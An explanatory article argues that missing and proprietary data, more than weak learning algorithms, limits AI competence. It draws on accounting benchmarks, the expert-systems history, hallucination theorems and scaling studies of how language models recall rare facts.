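# Proprietary data as a limit on AI competence: why a system that can learn may lack the data to learn from

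## The argument and the terms it uses

Today's AI systems get their abilities from data such as text, images, computer code and recordings of people at work. Developers took most of this data from the public internet, which lacks much of what people know. Some of the missing material concerns rare events, some is in the files of companies and hospitals, and some was never written down. Some researchers and engineers argue that these gaps now limit what AI can do more than any weakness in how the systems learn. They say much of the missing material is proprietary data, meaning data that a firm, institution or person holds and can withhold from others.

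In accounting, for example, a model trained on every textbook in print can explain what an accrual is (an expense booked before the invoice comes) and would probably pass an exam. To close a particular manufacturer's books at the end of the month, it would have to reconcile the bank statements, estimate the bills that have not yet arrived and settle the month's figures. For that it would need to know that the freight company bills six weeks late, that the costs of the owner's van are recorded in the wrong account, and that last year the auditors objected to how the firm valued its stock. These facts are not in any textbook and could not be deduced from textbooks. A newly hired accountant would not know them either, but would learn them over a few months on the job.

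Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, published a test of this kind of work in July 2026. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks set in 10 fictional companies, each frozen at month-end with its own accounts, business history, spreadsheets and PDFs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' marking criteria on a typical attempt. On 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution on any run.

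That result fits the missing-data explanation less well than it first appears to, because the models had the company's records. Roughly seven in ten failures by the top three models were failures of reasoning. A model would spot a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final journal entry. The models' training may have included very few examples of an accountant carrying a finding through to the final entry, in which case they lacked data about the skill even though they had data about the company. Another possibility is that they reason badly over long tasks of any sort. Mercor's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and much of the dispute over missing data concerns cases like this one.

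### What training produces

Training data is the collection of examples from which a system learns, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those examples into a trained model. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a very large set of random numbers. In rough outline, the algorithm feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more probable. After the algorithm has repeated this over trillions of words, the resulting numbers are the trained model.

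Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, they have the model try tasks and adjust it according to a reward. They can also leave the model as it is and use retrieval, which means looking up documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model along with the question. A firm that connects a model to its own ledgers uses retrieval.

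The argument depends on the difference between a learning algorithm and a trained model, which people often confuse. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), illustrates the difference with board games. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, can also master Go if it can train on it. The chess network generalises poorly, meaning that it performs badly on cases that differ from its training data, while the algorithm transfers very well. The claim that AI systems lack data is about trained models, so someone can hold it and still think the algorithms are excellent.

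### Coverage, quantity and quality

"Not enough data" can mean several things. Davidson separates three, crediting the division to Herbie Bradley.

- **Data quantity** is how much data there is of kinds already represented. A model trained on half of Wikipedia gains quantity from the other half.
- **Data quality** is how well the data demonstrates the facts or skills it contains. A developer who replaces rough answers to hard mathematics problems with an expert's step-by-step solutions has raised the quality.
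- **Data coverage** is the range of facts, situations and skills that the data contains at all. A model with no data on how to operate the machines in a factory has a gap in coverage, and more Wikipedia will not fill it.

Davidson's second example of coverage is more revealing than the factory. Suppose an AI model's training data includes plenty of finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows a person building one. The data covers the topic but not the skill. Accounting as a whole is much the same, since listed companies publish their accounts every year but hardly anyone publishes the work that went into them.

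Coverage and quantity are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If a situation appears three times in a trillion words, the data technically covers it, but three examples may be far too few to learn from. Coverage also depends on how narrowly one defines a situation. The training data of any large language model certainly includes financial documents, but it may not include examples of correcting the entry for a returned shipment invoiced in a foreign currency. How much thin coverage limits a learner depends largely on its sample efficiency, which is how few examples it needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner that needs three examples would do well on the situation that appears three times, while one that needs three thousand would do about as badly as if the situation were absent.

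### Four reasons why data may be missing

A system may lack data on an event because the event is rare. The long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system handles. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 different oddities can upset a month-end close, and each occurs once in 100,000 closes. About one close in ten will then contain an oddity. The records of 1,000 closes would contain only about 100 of the 10,000 kinds, so nearly every oddity that came up afterwards would be new to a model trained on those records.

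The record may be private, since companies keep detailed accounts of their own work but seldom let outsiders read them. *Finch*, a 2026 benchmark of finance and accounting work, draws on 15,000 files and 500,000 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose correspondence became public through a federal investigation. The benchmark also uses material from other financial institutions, but its reliance on a company that failed a quarter of a century ago as a main source suggests that researchers can get few real records.

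The data may not exist because nobody ever recorded the knowledge. People at work use a great deal of tacit knowledge, which is know-how they apply but have not written down and would sometimes struggle to put into words. For example, an accountant may glance at a supplier's total and think it looks high without recording why.

The data may also not exist yet. No archive, public or private, records how an untested compound will affect patients over twenty years. Builders of earlier AI systems, who relied on interviews with specialists, had the same problem. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that in many cases there were no human experts to interview.

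These reasons have different remedies. Private records require an owner willing to share them. Tacit knowledge requires someone to watch the work and record it, rare events require longer data collection or a good simulator, and undiscovered facts require experiments. The reasons also overlap. Warehouse fires are rare, an insurer's file on them is private, and the file probably doesn't include the loss adjuster's sense of which claims seem suspicious.

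### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the argument comes to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Competence at many tasks needs information that a system cannot infer from what it already has.
2. Present training needs many examples, so models learn rare cases badly.
3. The system often cannot make the missing data itself.
4. Better learning algorithms will not soon remove the need for that data.
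5. Much of the missing data is private or unrecorded.

**Conclusion:** the competence of AI systems follows the coverage of their data, and so differs from domain to domain.

Premise 1 concerns information that is absent from the data. Even a perfect learner with the same textbooks would not know when the freight company sends its bills. Premise 2 concerns information that is present but sparse, and it holds only for current training methods. A much better algorithm could make premise 2 false without affecting premise 1. Premise 4 therefore matters mainly for rare cases, because a better algorithm helps with a wholly absent fact only if that fact follows from something else in the data.

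Premise 3 rules out the obvious solution of using synthetic data, which is training data that a model or simulator produces rather than data recorded from the world. Developers already make such data. A chess program, for example, can generate as many games as needed by playing itself, because the rules of chess determine who won. A model has no comparable source of information about the freight company.

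Premise 5 gives a reason to expect the gaps to last, since developers cannot simply collect the missing data. The argument does not need this premise to describe today's systems, because its conclusion would fit them just as well if all the missing data were free to anyone who asked.

Most of the disagreement about these premises is over the words "many", "often", "soon" and "much". Davidson, for instance, grants that AI companies will at first lack data on how to perform most real-world jobs, but he rejects premise 4 because he expects AI-run research to produce algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people. The open questions are how much of the economy depends on information that a model could not work out for itself, and how long developers will need so many examples to teach models the rest.

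### The strong version

Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, states the thesis about as strongly as anyone in *A Stargate for Data*. He thinks the present recipe of pretraining (the initial training on bulk text) followed by reinforcement learning is already good enough to automate most knowledge work, given a little progress on algorithms and more computing power. The obstacle, in his view, is coverage of the workflows and edge cases that sit in private stores or in people's heads. He calls coverage "the binding constraint" and the internet a one-time subsidy, decades of writing that people digitised for other purposes and that AI developers could then use. He calls everything the subsidy left out "the dark matter of the internet". He states premise 1 directly when he writes that methods that learn from less data would be welcome, but that even unlimited data efficiency cannot replace data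 that does not exist.

DePue also argues that the far end of the long tail matters because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person beside it. Only a system that does the whole job removes that need, so the data behind the last 1% can be worth a price that would have looked absurd earlier on. He compares this to O-ring logic, the idea that when every part must work, one weak part spoils the value of the rest. Economists named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

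DePue's boldest claim is that frontier models would "surely" be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as they are at software engineering if developers had the same coverage of those fields as they have of code. He gives no measurement for this. Mercor's accounting results fit the claim only if one attributes the models' reasoning failures to a shortage of recorded accounting work.

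In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a researcher at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reaches the same conclusion from the history of language models. "Jagged" is a common word for the uneven abilities of these systems. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can reach expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. Von Werra argues that their abilities are uneven because the data is uneven.

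He compares three fields. AI systems became good at coding because software developers work in public. He counts 28 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, which include a record of who changed what and the arguments about why. Mathematics came next, and he argues that most of the gains came from gathering better data. The makers of one model, Qwen2.5-Math, assembled up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, some of it synthetic. Science lags because published papers report only the end of the research process. The design of experiments, the failed attempts and the discussion among colleagues rarely reach the web.

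Ease of checking could also explain this pattern. Code and mathematics have plentiful data, but a computer can also check many of the answers easily, and reinforcement learning works best where it can. Science has neither advantage, so comparing the three fields cannot show which of the two matters more. An earlier observation in the same essay is better evidence. The first generation of language models was already good at recipes, gift ideas and summaries of news articles, for which the web has plenty of text but no computer can mark the answer. Those models were poor at coding and mathematics, where checking is easy but good examples were scarce in the early datasets. This favours data coverage as the explanation, at least for models trained mainly by predicting text. It is weaker evidence about models that have since gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

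Von Werra also writes that language models show "no notable signs of generalization". The argument is stronger without this sweeping claim. Davidson's weaker claim that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited is enough for premise 2, and premise 1 would hold even if models generalised very well.

DePue and von Werra both assume that data determines how a model turns out, but they disagree about whether the data's owner can keep the benefit. DePue expects models to grow apart as each developer collects data the others do not have. He cites James Betker, an OpenAI engineer who argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour comes down to its dataset. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* reprints a passage in which Betker reports, from long experience of training generative models, that nearly all of them converge to the same point when given the same data and enough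 training. Von Werra expects publicly available frontier models to converge, because rivals can train on the outputs of any model they can query. He thinks only models that a company keeps in-house can keep an advantage.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The view that AI systems lack knowledge more than cleverness is about fifty years old. In the 1970s researchers began to build expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules taken from specialists in fields such as medicine and chemistry. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) listed acquiring the experts' knowledge among the main technical problems in building them. Interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules was slow, and the difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

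Ten years later, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) generalized the practical complaint into the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Its strongest example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from instrument readings. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allow 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds, mass spectra and basic chemistry reduced the number to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance readings left one. To match that through hardware alone, a computer would have had to be about 43 million times faster.

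Lenat and Feigenbaum also accounted for rare cases. They thought performance rises steeply with knowledge up to the level of a competent practitioner, after which each further piece of knowledge is useful but seldom needed. Their 1987 curve tracks how well a program performs a task, whereas DePue's claim about the last 1% concerns the value of being able to hand over the whole job, so the two only appear to be opposed.

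They argued that a program could not start by learning, because a program that knows little learns slowly. People would first have to write out by hand the knowledge everyone shares, such as the fact that water flows downhill. They estimated that this would take under a million entries, 200 person-years of labour and $50 million. Lenat began the work in a project named CYC. By 1995, the project had taken 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten axioms (Lenat 1995, *CYC*).

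Language models later learned a great deal of this knowledge from web text, without anyone having to finish the list. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that systems needed the knowledge but wrong to think they could not acquire it this way. Anyone who defends premise 4 today risks a similar mistake about which methods can supply the knowledge. In 1987 the scarce resource was the labour of writing down what everybody knew, whereas the present argument is mostly about things that few people know or that their owners will not share.

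By 2009 the web had made much more data available. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), argued from their experience at Google that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. A program for filling holes in photographs gave poor results with thousands of pictures to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions. They also noted that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded while easier language tasks had not, and attributed this to the available data. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so large sets of worked examples already existed "in the wild". Tasks that nobody performs in ordinary life had no such supply, and researchers had to pay skilled people to create one.

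Halevy and colleagues had already made a hopeful argument about coverage. They advised researchers to use available data instead of waiting for data that didn't exist. They also warned against throwing away rare events, because so much of the web consists of "individually rare but collectively frequent events". For many tasks, they thought, a billion or so examples come close to a closed set, containing more or less everything the system will need. DePue and von Werra would dispute this for the work they care about. They think that set is still incomplete, and that much of the missing data was never on the web.

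## What no learner can infer from the data it has

A system can cope with missing data if it can work out the missing facts from the ones it has. According to Premise 1, it cannot do this for many tasks. Whether that is right depends on the kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which do not. One of its examples of a systematic fact is that 17 is less than 124,398. Perhaps nobody had ever written that down, but anyone who understands numbers can see that it is true. The same goes for a sum, or for whether a chess position is checkmate. What a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, and a system cannot work it out by reading about food in general.

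Birthdays are arbitrary too, so no model can deduce one from data that lacks it, however it is trained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Better training might have led the model to respond that it didn't know.

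### A perfect learner's first day at work

Suppose a learner has read everything ever published, forgets nothing and draws every conclusion its reading supports. If it started work in the sales office of a building materials firm, it could do some of the job immediately but would have to ask about the rest.

| What it could work out | What someone would have to tell it |
|---|---|
| The total on an invoice, given the prices and quantities | The discount this customer negotiated |
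| That an order for 400 tonnes of sand for a garden path contains a mistake | Whether the customer meant 4 tonnes or 40 bags |
| The legal deadline for filing the firm's accounts | The date by which the owner wants to see a draft |
| How firms usually chase late payers | That this firm never chases its oldest customer |

The published record would be identical if any fact in the right-hand column were different. The firm could give the customer 5% off or 12% off, and no book or website would change. The learner can narrow the range, since discounts of 90% are rare, but it has no data that would let it infer the exact figure.

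Whether a fact is arbitrary therefore depends on the data one already has. A learner with last year's invoices could calculate the customer's discount by division. It could also learn from a few months of ledgers that the freight company in the earlier accounting example bills six weeks late.

The thought experiment supports premise 1, but the premise is fairly modest. Like the newly hired accountant, the learner could ask a colleague, who could answer most of its questions in a sentence. It may therefore be able to get the information it needs without further training. Missing facts are a serious obstacle only where there are too many to ask about, or where nobody can or will supply them.

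### Estimating how much is missing

The missing mass is the probability that the next case drawn is of a kind absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of training cases whose kind appears exactly once in the data.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000,000 mentions of facts and writes each on its own card, and 200,000 of the cards mention a fact that appears on no other card.

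1. The researcher shuffles the cards and sets one aside. The chance that it holds a fact found on no other card is 200,000 in 1,000,000, or 20%.
2. A learner studies the remaining 999,999 cards and then turns over the one set aside. It meets a fact that is new to it 20% of the time.
3. A second learner studies all 1,000,000 cards and then meets a fresh mention from the same source. It has seen only one card more than the first learner, so its chance of meeting a new fact is also about 20%.

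About 20% of future mentions should therefore be of facts that the collection does not contain. This share does not determine how many such facts there are. There could be hundreds of thousands or many millions, each very unlikely to come up.

The estimate is accurate when there are many mentions. The margin of error that Kalai and Vempala derive from earlier work is 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), where n is the number of mentions and δ is the chance that the true value falls outside the margin. For a million mentions and a δ of 1%, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, so the missing mass is between about 19.3% and 20.7%. With only 10,000 mentions, the margin would be about 7 points. The formula holds however common or rare the facts are, as long as the mentions are independent draws from one unchanging source.

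### Why a calibrated model must produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. They apply the idea to whole statements. If we group the statements that a calibrated model produces equally often, the group's total probability under the model matches its frequency in real text. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated.

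They make several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, and everything in them is true.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the model writes without a prompt.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training data gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true, so each is as likely as any other. In the strongest version of the theorem, each also has the same expected frequency.

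In the example, about 20% of the mentions in the source are of facts absent from the model's training data. To match the source, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements absent from that data. Nearly all such statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

In full, the theorem sets a minimum for the hallucination rate. With 99% confidence:

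hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − sampling error

With a million mentions, the sampling error is about 0.6 points. If false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, the preceding term in the bound is 0.03 points, and a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the once-seen share, so no general theorem of this kind could set a much higher minimum rate.

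The term that depends on the ratio of true to false statements can be large. For each person, one birthday is right and 364 are wrong, and at that ratio the term comes to 82 points. The 2024 theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about birthdays at this level of confidence, although its reasoning seems to fit them perfectly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models small enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the rate expected from perfect calibration, but the theorem allows for this because the models also became less calibrated as the share of once-seen records rose.

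Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The repetition taught the models no new facts, but they produced fewer falsehoods because they favoured facts they had already seen.

### Models that can say they don't know

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the 2024 theorem to cover answering questions and declining to answer them, as real chatbots do. In their model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from the plausible ones, and the training data contains some answers and some cases of "I don't know". They count the questions answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

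The theorem guarantees less than that rule of thumb because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples, this is nearly 12 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, only that a calibrated base model will get birthdays wrong at least about 8% of the time. With 100 million examples, the correction falls to 1.5 points and the minimum rises to about 18%. The term for wrong answers, which made the earlier bound useless for birthdays, is only half a point here.

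One step of the proof nearly restates premise 1. The training data does not depend on the answers to questions it never covers, so one can imagine that those answers are settled only after training, when the model is already fixed. No algorithm could have fitted the model to answers that did not yet exist.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it replies "I don't know" to everything else. They put much of the blame for continued hallucination on the tests developers use. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that says it doesn't know. This argument is reflected in the title of the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language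 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

A model that declines to answer still lacks the answer, however. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered, whatever the model's size or reasoning ability.

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, calculated the exact value of abstaining on yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9, so that answering is worthwhile only if one is at least 90% sure. With a missing mass of 20%, the best possible learner correctly answers the 80% of questions whose facts it has seen and abstains on the rest, averaging 0.8 points per question. A learner that guesses on the rest gets half of them wrong, and its average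 falls to zero. Abstaining therefore raises the average by 0.8 points, but leaves it 0.2 short of a perfect score, a gap equal to the missing mass.

Jiang's results also show that a modest amount of data can be enough when decisions follow a rule. Suppose the building-materials firm gives a discount on every order above a certain size. Each past order narrows the range in which the cut-off can lie, and after n orders the best learner's shortfall is on the order of 1/n, however many order sizes there are. That is roughly a tenth of a percent after 1,000 orders. If the owner instead decides customer by customer, on a whim, past decisions are no guide to new customers and the shortfall is again the missing mass.

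### Saying something new

The original theorem concerns calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that everything in the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Their main result is the converse, that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates.

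Assigning probability to unseen statements is like betting without information. If a model spreads its probability over many of them, most of it falls on false ones, and if it puts all of it on one, it has no way to pick a true one. If there are a million unseen statements for every fact that exists, then with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

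Without the assumption that unseen facts have equal expected frequency, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the training set, so the bound did not rule out that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such term. More data can still reduce the missing mass, but any probability that a model continues to put on new statements goes almost entirely to falsehoods.

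The experiments are less convincing than the proofs. Simple models were trained on 2,350 short customer reviews, and human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can pass as a review without being true, so the experiment mostly measured whether small models write coherent text.

The proof also assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, so its result is about arbitrary facts. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly compute sums that nobody has written down, and the same holds for mathematics more generally, where new truths follow from old ones.

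### Where the estimate fails

The most important assumption for the argument about proprietary data is that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Celebrities' birthdays appear on the web far more often than freight companies' billing habits. A model might have a missing mass of 5% for web text and close to 100% for questions about one firm's customers. Counting once-seen facts on the public web would not reveal this difference, because facts in private files could not have entered the sample. The theorems can explain why absent facts cause trouble, but estimating the missing mass for a particular job requires a sample of the questions that come up in it. Even that estimate would go out of date when the firm changed its price list.

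Another problem is that copying makes the estimate too low. If fifty news sites reprint the same press release, a single report looks like fifty independent mentions, which lowers the once-seen share. Developers reduce this error by removing many duplicates from training data, but they may not eliminate it.

The theorems also do not explain every factual error. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references to articles and books, since most references appear many times in the training data. They suggest that models may have too little capacity to store every reference. Actual models are also much worse at recalling rare facts than a perfect learner, which would need to see a fact only once.

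Retrieval changes what counts as missing. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its document store as one system whose data includes both the training data and the documents. Adding the firm's invoices to the store would then remove the customer's discount from the missing mass. If neither the training data nor the documents contain the discount, it remains part of the missing mass.

A learner can fail to infer a fact even when the available data determine it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. The scrambled text may determine the original completely, yet no ordinary computer could recover it in a reasonable time without the key. Other questions, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running, have answers determined by exact rules, but no single program can answer them in every case. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*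 (2026) considers systems that may abstain on such questions. A system that always abstains makes no errors, so the difficulty is to avoid errors while still guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. More recorded examples would not remove these limits, although the key, a short piece of private data, would be enough to decrypt the message.

### Facts that are partly inferable

Most of what people need to know at work falls somewhere between arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit. One version of their theorem allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but its guarantee weakens as these differences in likelihood grow, and it guarantees nothing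 if enough people have predictable lunches.

A learner can partly infer a local building rule it has not read. If a homeowner asks how high a fence may be at the front of a corner plot, a learner that has read other towns' rules could infer that there is probably a limit, since drivers need to see round the corner, and could guess the figure from a regional model code. If 80% of towns copy the code, its guess will be right 80% of the time. That is good enough if the homeowner needs to be 75% sure before ordering the fence, but not if she needs to be 90% sure. The other towns' rules do not show whether hers is an exception, so the learner would need her town's own rules to find out.

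Medical diagnosis relies more on inference. Human bodies are much alike, so records of other patients can teach a learner which diseases usually cause a given set of symptoms and how common each disease is. But two diseases may produce the same symptoms in the same kind of patient, and then even a perfect learner can give only the probability of each. It could work out which blood test would tell them apart but not the result, which, unlike the fence rule, does not exist until someone takes the blood.

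## How often a language model must meet a fact to recall it

Language models usually need to meet a fact many times to recall it, and according to premise 2 this is why they learn rare cases badly. The premise is easy to test with facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in a body of text and then ask a model about it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared language models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than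 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough, since only a third of the matching documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents.

More web text of the same sort would probably not help much, because it would add little coverage of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others (rank correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.97). Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. The researchers extended that trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 600,000 times the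 size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models of 2026.

### Trading size against rarity

Later work suggests that size is much more useful. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with about 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, publisher and identifier of 8,913 references against scholarly databases. Each reference's score was the product of two ratings, one for how closely it matched a real work and one for its relevance to the topic.

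One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four compared its ratings with those of human judges. The ratings matched in 94.4% of cases, and the service never rated a fabricated reference as real.

For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the results roughly followed this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- **Quality** is the average score of a model's references on a topic, from 0 to 1.
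- **P** is the number of parameters, in billions.
- **S** is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for how much the training data contains about it.
- **α** and **β** set how strongly quality depends on size and on the topic. The fitted values are 1.48 and 0.46.
- **γ** sets the overall level. Its fitted value is −5.19.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

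The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size accounts for 42% and the topic for another 18%. Smith and colleagues report 74–94% within single families of models, such as Meta's Llama series, but each of those fits uses only three to six model sizes. Something other than size and topic clearly matters, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05 although both have 8 billion parameters.

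The ratio of β to α gives the rate at which size makes up for rarity. If a topic has ten times fewer papers, the term β log₁₀ S falls by 0.46. To restore the total, a model must be larger by a factor of 10^(0.46/1.48), which is about 2. A simpler measure, whether the model gives the exact title of a real paper, puts the factor at about 1.8. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model size | Topic with 1,000,000 papers | Topic with 1,000 papers |
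|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.51 |

A 70-billion-parameter model does as well on the thousand-paper topic as an 8-billion-parameter model does on the million-paper one. A developer can therefore recover some rare facts without more data, by training a larger model on the same text. The larger model also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

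Doubling a model's size is expensive, however, and some topics are many times rarer than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both, although their published, rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. A larger model also can't make up for a complete lack of data, because the formula's score approaches zero at any size as S approaches zero.

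### What the number of papers measures

The twofold figure is less exact than it looks, because S reflects both how often facts recur and how many there are. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

This could bias the result in either direction. A model asked for ten references on climate change can pick from more than a million works, whereas ten on rural dropout prevention would be nearly a third of those in the catalogue. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from the number of acceptable answers. But most new papers introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones, so a topic with a tenth as many papers might mention each of its facts about a third as often. In that case, a model would have to be roughly four times as large, rather than twice as large, to make up for a fact being ten times rarer.

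Smith and colleagues also lacked access to the models' training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to a direct count by estimating how often each fact appears in the training text of OLMo, an open model. Recall again rose with the logarithm of frequency. This relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger over time.

### Why rare facts get lost

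Smith and colleagues suggest that models lose rare facts through interference. In their account, a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. A model is trained on far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, looking up one fact also retrieves a little of many others.

The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions it is about 1%, and with 1,000,000 it is about 0.1%. The model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than this background noise. More mentions strengthen the signal and a larger model has less noise, so either can help.

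The smallest models' mistakes are consistent with common facts drowning out rare ones. When asked about political science, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced nine references, and eight were to the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

Smith and colleagues did not look inside the models, and they say only that their data is consistent with this mechanism. Training may also erase rare facts. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models learned one set of facts after another, and their recall of the earlier facts fell almost to zero. A fact that appears only near the start of training could disappear in the same way. The cause matters for premise 2, because a developer might prevent erasure by reordering the training data, without a larger model or new text.

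### Famous subjects and obscure facts

A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts such as when an institution was founded or what a computer scientist works on, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Li later removed 89 faulty or ambiguous questions. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size alone explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

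Li's method of choosing questions probably tightened this fit. Li used six models of increasing strength to set the tiers, and discarded questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This left questions on which larger models tend to do better.

Li measured an institution's or place's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For the most obscure subjects, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about founding years. For the most prominent, they correctly answered 73% about names but only 47% about years. The gap may be due to how often documents mention each fact, since thousands of them could name a famous bridge without mentioning when it opened.

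Models also recalled the founding years of academic journals better than those of similarly prominent towns. A journal's name and dates recur in citations, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Li concludes, from proxies and not a direct count, that recall depends on how many documents state the particular fact. If Li is right, a model's familiarity with a large company is a poor predictor of whether it knows the company's payment terms.

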